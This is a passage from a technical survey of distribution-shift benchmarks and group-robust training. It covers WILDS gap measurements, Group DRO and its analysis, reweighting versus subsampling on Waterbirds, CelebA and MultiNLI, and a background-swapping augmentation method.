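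Test accuracy is less precise than the large number of patches might lead readers to think, because the patches come from only ten slides at one hospital. If they were independent, the standard error at 70.3% accuracy would be about 0.16 points. The difference between the fourth and fifth hospitals also shows how much the results depend on which hospital researchers use for testing. The WILDS team advises against developing methods on Camelyon17 alone, although it is small and quick to train on.

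### Amazon and the reviewer at the 10th percentile

The Amazon task is to predict a rating of one to five stars from the text of a review. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people. The validation and test sets each have 1,334 other people, with 75 reviews per person. Koh and colleagues calculate a model's accuracy for each test reviewer and use the 10th percentile as its score, so about nine in ten reviewers get better predictions than the score indicates. Accuracy for the single worst reviewer would be a much noisier measure.

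For ERM, accuracy is 71.9% on average and 53.8% at the 10th percentile, a gap of 18.1 points. Accuracy for individual reviewers ranges from 12% to 100%. Some of this variation is chance, because each reviewer's accuracy is measured on only 75 reviews. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, the 10th percentile would be about 65.4%, so chance alone would produce about 6.5 of the 18.1 points.

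Little of the gap comes from the reviewers being new. For reviewers whose other reviews were in the training set, ERM averages 74.7% accuracy, with a 10th percentile of 57.3%. The 10th percentile is only 3.5 points lower for new reviewers. The dataset therefore mainly measures how unevenly a model serves different people, even though it formally includes domain generalization.

### How much of a drop comes from the shift

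The simplest way to measure a drop is to train one model and compare its results on new data from the training domains with its results on the test domains. But the test domains might just be harder. Write $A(P \to Q)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on distribution $P$ and tested on $Q$. The simple comparison then splits into two parts:

$$A(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - A(\text{train} \to \text{test}) = \underbrace{A(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - A(\text{test} \to \text{test})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{A(\text{test} \to \text{test}) - A(\text{train} \to \text{test})}_{\text{cost of the shift}}.$$

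Only the second part measures harm from the shift, and both of its terms are measured on the same test distribution. A robust training method might recover that part, but it cannot make densely packed wheat easier to count.

GlobalWheat's training images are from Europe and its test images are from other continents. ERM has an accuracy of 77.1% on new images from the European sessions and 51.2% on the test images, a drop of 25.9 points. Koh and colleagues then replaced part of the training set with half of the test images and tested on the other half. Accuracy on that half was 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the model trained only on European images. By this measure, the shift lowers accuracy by 13.7 points, about half of the apparent drop. In two American sessions where leaves hid some of the wheat heads, even the model trained on images from those sessions reached only 48.9% and 34.7%.

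Koh and colleagues describe five ways of getting the in-distribution figure:

| Comparison | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Train and test on the test distribution | Needs as much labeled data from the test domains as the normal training set has |
| Mixed-to-test | Train on a mixture of both distributions, test on the test distribution | May underestimate in-distribution performance, because one model has to fit both |
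| Train-to-train | Train and test on the training distribution | Confuses the shift with differences in difficulty |
| Average | Use average performance as the benchmark for the worst group | Confuses the shift with differences in difficulty between groups |
| Random split | Shuffle all the data and divide it at random | Changes the test distribution |

"WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts" prefers to keep the test distribution fixed, but none of the ten datasets has enough labeled data for a fair test-to-test comparison. A train-to-train comparison is a reasonable substitute for iWildCam and Py150. Each has many cameras or repositories, and those used for training were chosen at random, so neither the training nor the test distribution should be much harder than the other.

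The main results for ERM are as follows. PovertyMap's figures are correlations, and the rest are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Dataset | Comparison | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
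| GlobalWheat | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The gaps are hard to compare between rows because the scores and comparisons differ. CivilComments has the largest gap, but its comparison does not separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the groups.

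Where Koh and colleagues made two comparisons, the gaps often differed greatly. On FMoW, the gap in worst-region accuracy is 26.0 points in the train-to-train comparison and 16.3 in the mixed-to-test comparison. On Camelyon17, moving one of the ten test slides into training raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, which gives a mixed-to-test gap of 11.9 points, compared with 22.9 train-to-train. The 11.9 is probably too low, because one slide is very little data from the new hospital. On PovertyMap, the mixed-to-test gap was larger, at 0.15 compared with 0.12.

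Koh and colleagues also measured in-distribution performance with models tuned for the shifted data, which makes the gaps between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance slightly too small. The effect is largest on Camelyon17, where tuning on the training hospitals instead raises in-distribution accuracy from 93.2% to 98.7%.

### Datasets that did not qualify

Koh and colleagues also report on datasets that they considered but left out. Their analysis of police stops in New York is the clearest case of a disparity that a distribution shift did not cause. Under the city's "stop-and-frisk" policy, officers stopped pedestrians they suspected of carrying a weapon. The task was to predict whether the person had one from what an officer could observe before the stop. Officers found a weapon in 3.5% of the 506,283 stops in the data. Koh and colleagues say they oppose the policy as discriminatory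 and used the data only as a realistic example.

When the model's threshold was set to catch 60% of all weapons, its precision (the share of flagged stops in which the person really had a weapon) was 36.2% for white pedestrians, 18.3% for Hispanic pedestrians and 13.5% for Black pedestrians. This looks like the familiar pattern of a model that fails a minority, and the natural remedy would be to give more weight to the group with the worst result.

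Koh and colleagues tested that idea by training a second model only on stops of Black pedestrians, with the same number of training examples. Its precision for Black pedestrians was 13.1%, slightly lower than the first model's. Training only on stops in the Bronx, the borough with the worst result, didn't help there either. More than 90% of the stops were of Black or Hispanic people, so these groups were not rare in the training data. They conclude that the data is noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Reweighting the training examples could not be expected to fix that.

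Other plausible shifts did little harm. A model that recognized objects in driving scenes was 87.1% accurate on a mixture of day and night images and 89.7% accurate on images taken outside daytime. Going from New York to California lowered its accuracy by one point. On Amazon reviews from after 2013, models trained on reviews up to 2013 were at most 1.1 points less accurate than models trained on the later years. In a similar experiment with Yelp reviews, the loss was at most about 3 points.

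ENCODE, a genomics dataset included in the package, missed the official ten for a different reason. The task is to predict where certain proteins bind to DNA in new types of cell, and performance generally dropped. But for one of the two proteins, models did clearly better when trained and tested on a single cell type than on a mixture, even without any shift. This suggested the model or its inputs could not capture the variation between cell types, in which case a more robust training method would be unlikely to help.

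Because Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large performance drops, the WILDS gaps cannot show how often real-world shifts are harmful. The rejected datasets suggest that many shifts are fairly mild.

### From metadata to groups

The WILDS package provides an input, a label and *metadata* for each example. The metadata records details such as the camera used or the identities mentioned. A *Grouper* uses one or more fields chosen by the researcher to sort examples into groups, with a numbered group for every combination of the fields' values. On iWildCam, the field "location" produces one group per camera. On CivilComments, the label and the field for Black identity produce four groups, and the label with all eight identity fields produces $2^9 = 512$.

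The groups used for training can therefore differ from those used for scoring. Each CivilComments example belongs to exactly one of the 512 combinations, but it can count toward several of the 16 overlapping groups that determine the score. Researchers have to choose which grouping to use for training.

The package has two loaders for training batches. The standard loader shuffles all the examples, as ERM requires. The group loader first picks some groups and then draws the same number of examples from each, so a batch of 16 from two groups has eight from each. By default, every group is equally likely to be picked, so each example from a small group is drawn more often than one from a large group. In iWildCam, for example, cameras have between 1 and 8,494 pictures, with a median of 194. If the largest camera and a median one are both in training, each picture from the median camera is drawn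 about 44 times as often as one from the largest.

WILDS fixes the scoring for each dataset with a function called `eval`, which takes the model's predictions, the correct labels and the metadata, and returns the official scores. Papers that use it all define the worst region or the 10th percentile the same way, so they avoid the confusion over averages that affects Waterbirds. Version 2.0 added unlabeled data but kept the same labeled splits and scores (Sagawa, 2022, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*).

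## Training with group labels: reweighting and Group DRO

The group loader in the WILDS package gives rare domains more influence by drawing the same number of examples from each group in a batch. Researchers can do the same on Waterbirds if they know the group of every training image. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test, uses the same labels but adjusts each group's influence during training according to the network's loss on that group.

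### Three ways to combine the group losses

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on the training images of group $g$ for a network with weights $\theta$, and let $m$ be the number of groups, which is four for Waterbirds. ERM, reweighting and Group DRO combine these group losses differently:

$$\text{ERM: } \min_\theta \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} L_g(\theta), \qquad \text{reweighting: } \min_\theta \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta), \qquad \text{Group DRO: } \min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

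In reweighting, researchers fix the group weights $w_g$ before training. They usually set $w_g = 1/m$, which gives every group the same influence whatever its size. One image of a waterbird on land then counts as much as about 62 images of landbirds on land, because the groups have 56 and 3,498 images.

The three objectives can disagree about which network is better. Here are two imaginary networks, with their losses on each group and the value of each objective:

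| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | ERM | Equal weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.575 | 1.2 |
| Network B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.6 |

Network A is far better by the ERM objective because the two groups with high losses make up only 5% of the training set. It is also slightly better with equal weights because its two low losses offset the two high ones. Network B is better only by the Group DRO objective. A loss of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of about 55% for the correct label, so network B would classify a typical image from any group correctly, but only by a small margin. Network A would classify landbirds on land correctly with high confidence but would typically misclassify waterbirds on land, where a loss of 1.2 corresponds to a 30% probability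 for the correct label.

Researchers need group labels for the training images, but not for the images the trained network classifies, because the network takes only the image as input.

### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Group DRO is a form of distributionally robust optimization, a family of methods that minimize the highest expected loss over a set of distributions the test data might have. One common set contains every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. If that distance is large, the set includes implausible distributions, and the model can be too pessimistic. Group DRO limits the set to mixtures of known groups. Earlier researchers had applied it to shifts in labels and in data sources. Sagawa and colleagues studied it in networks large enough to fit every training image, and gave a new algorithm for training them.

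Suppose that group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the test data. The loss on this mixture is $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, an average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest when the mixture consists entirely of the worst group. Therefore

$$\max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) = \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Network A has a loss of 1.0 on an equal mixture of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and a loss of 1.2 on waterbirds on land alone. No mixture gives a higher loss. Researchers can therefore find the highest loss over all possible mixtures by computing the loss on each of the four groups.

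This equality holds only if the distribution of images within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, a later extension of Group DRO, also notes this restriction. The equality concerns losses, not accuracies. In practice, researchers can minimize only the losses on the training images, which may be much lower than the losses on new images.

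### How the group weights change during training

The left side of the equality suggests an algorithm. Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight $q_g$ for each group, and alternate between changing these weights to increase the weighted loss and changing the network to reduce it. Each step has four parts:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with every group equally likely, and draw a training image from it.
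2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that image and multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the network's weights, scaled by $q_g$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta).$$

Here $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta_\theta$ is the step size for the network. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use batches of images, so several group weights can change at once.

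Network A can serve as an example. Suppose that all four group weights start at 0.25 and that $\eta_q = 1$:

| Group | Loss | exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.28 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.42 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.16 |

The next gradient step therefore gives waterbirds on land three times the influence of landbirds on land. If the losses stayed the same, the weight of waterbirds on land would rise to 0.59 after a second update and 0.98 after ten. In real training the losses change, because the network improves fastest on the groups with the most weight. Once another group has the highest loss, its weight starts to catch up.

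A step size of 1 is large. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses 0.01 to train with Group DRO on groups found by an earlier method. With that value, one update in the example would leave every weight between 0.249 and 0.252.

An earlier algorithm for Group DRO picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. A likely reason is that a few images give only a rough estimate of a group's loss, so the choice of worst group can switch back and forth. The exponential update bases the weights on losses over many steps. For the same number of epochs, its running time is within 5% of ordinary training.

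Sagawa and colleagues also prove that the algorithm converges when the loss is *convex*, which means that its graph has no separate valleys. After $T$ steps, they average the network weights over all the steps and compare the result with the best possible solution. Its expected excess in worst-group loss is at most

$$m\sqrt{\frac{40}{T}\left(R^2 S^2 + K^2 \log m\right)},$$

where $R$, $S$ and $K$ are upper limits on the size of the network weights, the gradients and the loss. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps. Doubling the number of groups slightly more than doubles the bound, which is one reason to avoid very many groups. But the loss of a ResNet-50 is not convex, so the theorem does not apply to Waterbirds, and the case for using the algorithm there is experimental.

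Theorists are still working on the non-convex case. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) includes Group DRO as one of its applications. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) still alternates between updating the group weights and the network, but first replaces each training example with a harder version to allow for changes within a group.

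### Why a perfect fit leaves Group DRO little to improve

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained ResNet-50 with Group DRO on the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, in the same three settings as for ERM. They trained in batches of 128 and did not alter the images. The L2 penalty had a coefficient of 0.0001 in its standard form and 1.0 in its strong form. They tuned the learning rate (the step size $\eta_\theta$) for ERM and used the same value for Group DRO.

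| Setting | ERM, worst group, test | Group DRO, worst group, test | Group DRO, worst group, training | Group DRO, average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, 300 epochs | 60.0% | 76.9% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| Early stopping after one epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% | 74.2% | 93.2% |

With standard settings, both networks classified every training image correctly and had almost no training loss. If every group's loss is close to zero, so are the average loss, the average with groups weighted equally, and the maximum group loss. A network trained with ERM is therefore already close to optimal for Group DRO. Extra weight makes little difference, because a loss of 0.0001 multiplied by 62 is still 0.0062.

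A strong penalty or early stopping leaves some training loss, and the objective determines how that loss is distributed across images. With the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of its worst training group correctly, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. Regularization also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so Group DRO kept much of this advantage on test images.

In the early-stopping row, Group DRO's training accuracy is lower than its test accuracy. This would make sense if the training figure was averaged over an epoch in which the network was still improving.

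Under standard settings, Group DRO's worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds was 16.9 points higher than ERM's. The standard error of that difference, on 642 test images, is about 2.5 points, so sampling error cannot explain it. On CelebA both methods had 41.1%, and on MultiNLI ERM had 65.7% and Group DRO 66.4%. Sagawa and colleagues write that Group DRO brought no improvement under these settings, which is true of CelebA and roughly true of MultiNLI, but not of Waterbirds.

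One possible explanation is that many different networks fit all the training images, and the course of training affects which one results. Early on, while the losses are still high, Group DRO gives extra weight to waterbirds on land. That could steer the network toward features of the bird before the training loss vanishes. Sagawa and colleagues did not test this. Their argument still explains why the Group DRO *objective* cannot distinguish between two networks that both fit every training image, but those networks may perform differently on new images.

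In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) had the same problem with *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. They applied it to networks trained with ERM on datasets other than Waterbirds. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 retraining images correctly, so the loss was negligible and retraining changed little. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, the initial accuracy was only 81.6%, and DFR raised worst-group test accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. However, that dataset also provided 93 retraining images per group instead of eight, so the remaining loss may not be the only reason for the improvement.

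### The group adjustment

Regularization doesn't close the gap between training and test accuracy equally for all groups. With the strong L2 penalty, the Waterbirds network trained with Group DRO lost 15.4 points between training and test images in its smallest group, but only 1.0 point in its largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term that depends on group size:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

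The added term is a rough estimate of how much higher the loss will be on new images. Its square root comes from general theoretical bounds, in which the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The constant $C$ is a hyperparameter, and $C = 2$ gave the best worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds. The terms are then

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{56}} \approx 0.267 \ \text{(waterbirds on land)}, \qquad \frac{2}{\sqrt{3{,}498}} \approx 0.034 \ \text{(landbirds on land)}.$$

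These two groups tie for worst only when the training loss is about 0.23 lower on waterbirds on land than on landbirds on land, for example 0.05 on the small group and 0.28 on the large one.

The extra term is a constant, so it has no gradient and affects the network only through the group weights. In the worked example above, it would raise the new weight of waterbirds on land from 0.42 to 0.46. It would have no effect in ERM, because adding a constant to an average loss doesn't change which network minimizes it.

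On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting errors in that group by more than a third, while training-weighted average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps between groups were already more even, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. When the adjustment was too large, at $C = 4$, the smaller groups did better at the expense of the larger ones.

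Anyone who reproduces these experiments should check how $C$ is set. Delzer and Bender adjusted $C$ during training, using a procedure that is in the published Group DRO code but is not described in the 2019 paper.

### Group DRO against fixed weights

In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, searching over L2 penalties and keeping the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. For Group DRO on the two image datasets, they also tried values of $C$ from 0 to 5, but only at a single penalty strength, to limit the advantage of an extra hyperparameter. Reweighting here means sampling every group equally often.

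| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Reweighting, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

On Waterbirds, reweighting alone provides 24.3 of the 27.7 points that Group DRO gains over ERM, and the remaining 3.4 points are only about twice their standard error. Most of the benefit therefore comes from giving the rare groups more influence rather than from adjusting that influence during training. Later work on balancing the data, covered in the next section, builds on this finding.

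MultiNLI provides stronger evidence for Group DRO. Reweighting did slightly worse than ERM on this dataset, apparently because it put too much emphasis on the rare group and too little on the others. Reweighting gives all groups equal weight, even though some are easier to fit than others.

ERM is more accurate than Group DRO on Waterbirds when there is no distribution shift. On images with the same mixture of groups as the training set, the error rate is 3.0% with ERM and 6.5% with Group DRO.

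Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, then under mild conditions there are fixed group weights for which the Group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss. But finding those weights is as hard as solving the Group DRO problem itself.

For non-convex losses, suitable weights need not exist. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two training examples. The version below keeps their worst-case losses of 0.6 and 1.0, and sets the remaining losses to zero for simplicity. Suppose training can produce one of three networks:

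| Network | Loss on example 1 | Loss on example 2 | Worst loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | $w_2$ |
| Q | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | $w_1$ |
| R | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO would select R if each example were treated as its own group. But no choice of weights gives R the lowest weighted loss. When two weights add up to 1, the smaller one is at most 0.5, so either P or Q has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, which is lower than R's 0.6.

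This could not happen if the loss were convex, because a network halfway between P and Q would then have a loss of at most 0.5 on each example, and R would not be the Group DRO solution.

The counterexample shows that fixed weights can fail, but not how often they do. On Waterbirds, the simplest choice of weights performed nearly as well as Group DRO, and Sagawa and colleagues did not search for better ones.

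### Coarse, missing and nearly empty groups

Group DRO depends on the groups that researchers give it, but those groups need not be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without the gender labels, instead using a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses and an oval face. Together with hair color, these gave 64 groups. With these groups, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

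Finer groups can make Group DRO perform worse on other datasets. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) used existing records about images as the groups. At a step size of 1.0, Group DRO scored 52.5% with cell lines as groups but 42.3% with plates. The paper concludes that groups have to be relevant to the task and that very fine ones fragment the training signal.

Group DRO does not protect a group that researchers leave out of its objective. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. They divide the data into groups, take a network with the lowest average loss (the ERM network), and then drop one group from the Group DRO objective. For at least one choice of dropped group, either the ERM network is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some optimal Group DRO network has a higher loss than the ERM network on the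 dropped group. The theorem does not imply that every omitted group does worse than under ERM.

Incomplete group labels can still help. In an experiment on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the training methods had access to patients' race but not their gender, and accuracy was measured on combinations of the two. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 69.6%, compared with 41.7% for ERM. But retraining the classifier with balanced classes, without any group labels in training, reached 71.1%. Much of Group DRO's gain may therefore come from correcting the imbalance between classes.

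Group DRO cannot give more weight to rare groups that are missing from the training set. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, removed all 240 images of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land from the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy with Group DRO fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, slightly below ERM's 33.4%. The two remaining groups differed in both bird and background, so a network could satisfy the Group DRO objective using only the background.

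Several spurious attributes together can create almost the same situation. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, added four artificial cues, such as a colored tint and a border, to pictures of cats and dogs. Each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time. Among 8,000 training images, the expected number in which all four cues are misleading is $8{,}000 \times 0.05^4 = 0.05$, so there are probably none. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4%, compared with 0.0% for ERM and 70.9% for a network trained on images with all four cues randomized.

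### Group DRO as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Rudner and colleagues called Group DRO "a standard baseline for group robustness". Researchers still compare new methods with it, but its 91.4% from 2019 is no longer a leading result on Waterbirds. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on generating additional training data, lists 89.9% for Group DRO and 92.9% for DFR. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) finds that methods that train with group labels, including Group DRO, bring larger gains than methods that don't, but that DFR is competitive and better in several settings.

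Recent reruns have also had trouble matching the old figure. The table includes one from *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026), which applies Group DRO to the last layer only. All figures are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds.

| Experiment | Training and choice of model | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Tuned regularization, best epoch by worst-group validation accuracy | 63.7% | 91.4% | not tested |
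| Alavi | Same optimizer for every method, last epoch | 74.1% | 86.3% | 92.2% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | Early stopping by ordinary validation accuracy | 74.9% | 82.2% | 90.7% |
| Octadion and colleagues | Last layer only, the rest of the network frozen | 51.0% | 65.4% | 81.2% |

Octadion and colleagues trained only the last layer, on features from a ResNet-50 with a deliberately simple training setup, and measured accuracy on a different pool of images, so their result is not a failed replication. ERM and DFR also scored well below their published figures in this setup. The result does show that a paper can list "Group DRO" as a baseline when the method was applied to only a small part of the network.

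Alavi and, separately, Roder and Schweighofer trained the whole network, so their experiments are closer to the original. Group DRO is still better than ERM in both, but by 12.2 and 7.3 points instead of 27.7. The gap is smaller partly because ERM scores more than 10 points higher than in 2019, and partly because Group DRO scores lower. Model selection is a plausible reason for the lower Group DRO score. Sagawa and colleagues used group labels on the balanced validation set to choose the epoch, the penalty and the group adjustment. Alavi took the last epoch, and Roder and Schweighofer deliberately avoided using background labels to decide when to stop training. The 91.4% is therefore better understood as the result of Group DRO combined with careful tuning on group-labeled images.

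Many papers copy the 2019 Group DRO results instead of training the method again. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* does this for both Waterbirds and CelebA. The copied Waterbirds figure is higher than recent reruns achieve, so it is harder for a new method to beat. Copying the 2019 ERM result would instead make a new method's improvement look larger than it is. Copying matters less on CelebA, where Alavi measured 87.6% for Group DRO, close to the original 88.9%.

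Delzer and Bender found that tuning is hardest when data is scarce. In most of their datasets, they gave each method only eight training images and two validation images from each minority group. With two images, a group's validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Group DRO, applied to networks already trained with ERM, had a higher worst-group accuracy than DFR in seven of nine experiments. In six of the nine, it did worse than a method that adds artificially altered images to the training set.

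Delzer and Bender tested Group DRO on recognizing smiles in CelebA photographs with a misleading watermark. Its worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with correct group labels, below the uncorrected network's 7.3%, but rose to 40.8% with error-prone labels from an automated tool. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings mainly to choosing the model with only two validation images per minority group.

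## Rebalancing, editing and generating the training images

Group DRO changes how much each training image counts, but it cannot add images that the training set lacks. Other methods keep ERM's average loss and change the training set by discarding images, editing them or generating new ones.

### Discarding images until the groups are equal

The simplest method is *group subsampling*. On Waterbirds, a researcher keeps all 56 training images of waterbirds on land and draws 56 at random from each of the other three groups. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 images, or 4.7%. As in the test set, the background no longer helps predict the label. The researcher then trains with ERM as usual.

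*Class subsampling* equalizes only the number of images in each class, so it doesn't need background labels. It keeps all 1,113 waterbirds and draws the same number of landbirds, but the background still matches the bird in about 95% of the images.

There are theoretical reasons why group subsampling can work better than reweighting, even though it discards images and reweighting gives the groups the same balance without discarding any.

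### Why discarding can beat reweighting

In 2020, Shiori Sagawa, Aditi Raghunathan, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang found that a larger network can do worse on minority groups than a smaller one, even when training gives those groups extra weight. They attribute this to the larger network's tendency to memorize as few examples as possible. A network that fits every training image has to memorize the ones its general rule gets wrong. On Waterbirds, the background rule is wrong on 184 + 56 = 240 training images. If the network's best rule for recognizing the birds themselves is wrong on more than 240, the background rule requires less memorizing.

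Reweighting leaves the same 240 images as exceptions to the background rule. After group subsampling, the rule fails on 112 of 224 images, so a network that relied on it would have to memorize half the training set.

The result about size applies to reweighted training. In later experiments with pretrained networks and plain ERM, larger networks did at least as well on the worst group, and on Waterbirds they improved steadily with size.

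Youbi Idrissi and colleagues give a second reason, which theorists have proved only for linear classifiers. Let $m$ be an example's margin, which measures how confidently the classifier gets it right. When $m$ is large, the loss is about $e^{-m}$. Equal group weights make a waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land, and

$$62\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln 62)} \approx e^{-(m - 4.1)}.$$

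The extra weight therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by 4.1. Without regularization, the margins keep growing during training, so a fixed shift of 4.1 eventually makes no difference. The classifier approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, whatever the weights. Subsampling can remove some of those nearest examples, which moves the boundary.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation adapted from the 2020 work. One input feature reliably indicates the label. A second is right about 90% of the time but is four times as large, so the classifier learns it faster. Another 1,200 features are noise. A classifier trained with ERM relied on the second feature and used the noise to memorize the exceptions. Group subsampling led the classifier to use the reliable feature. Reweighting did too, but only if training stopped at the right moment.

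*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to balance the groups lowers the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. In such data, large groups tend to contain the most extreme examples, which strongly influence the classifier's decision boundary.

Balancing can hurt performance when the test data have the same mixture as the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in regularized linear regression, some reliance on a spurious feature can lower the loss on such data.

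### How close simple balancing comes to Group DRO

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods with Group DRO, choosing every model by its worst-group validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Labels used in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Class | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| Class subsampling | Class | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% |
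| Class reweighting | Class | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% |
| Group reweighting | Class and group | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% |
| Group subsampling | Class and group | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Class and group | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |

On Waterbirds, 224 images were enough to match Group DRO trained on the full training set. The 2-point lead is within the variation between runs, since Group DRO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

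ERM's 85.5% is more surprising, because it scored 63.7% in the original 2019 experiments. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM as thoroughly as the other methods, and their best setting peaked after about 257 of 360 epochs. Careful tuning with group labels on the validation set seems to have produced most of the improvement that earlier researchers credited to special training methods.

Group subsampling also depends less on regularization than group reweighting and Group DRO do. With only weak regularization and no early stopping, its worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points over four datasets, while accuracy fell by 12.0 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for Group DRO. An epoch of group subsampling took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for Group DRO.

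Reweighting resembles subsampling when training stops early. The best reweighting setting on Waterbirds stopped after three epochs. If each epoch draws 4,795 images, those three epochs include each waterbird on land about 64 times and omit about a third of the landbirds on land.

MultiNLI is the exception. Only 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the misleading negation words, so a network has to learn other features. Group subsampling discards about 96% of the pairs to remove a fairly mild correlation, and it scores 9.1 points lower than group DRO, which keeps them all.

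Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either these benchmarks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the additional data. The first explanation is plausible for Waterbirds, because the network has already learned from ImageNet and needs few new examples to tell the birds apart.

### Swapping the backgrounds

Group subsampling needs at least a few images from every group. Roder and Schweighofer designed AutoBackSwap, published in June 2026, to work without any minority images. It makes new combinations from the existing birds and backgrounds:

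1. An annotator lays a 16 × 16 grid over each of 287 training images and marks the squares that contain the bird. This took a little over four hours in total.
2. A small network, the detector, learns from these images to predict which squares contain a bird. It then processes the whole training set.
3. The method cuts out each bird and, separately, removes it from its background. It uses a strict threshold for the cutout, so that little background comes along, and a looser one for the removal, so that no part of the bird stays behind.
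4. An image generator fills the hole in each background.
5. During training, the method repeatedly picks a bird and a background at random, rotates, resizes or shifts the bird, and pastes it in. The classifier learns from these composites with ordinary ERM.

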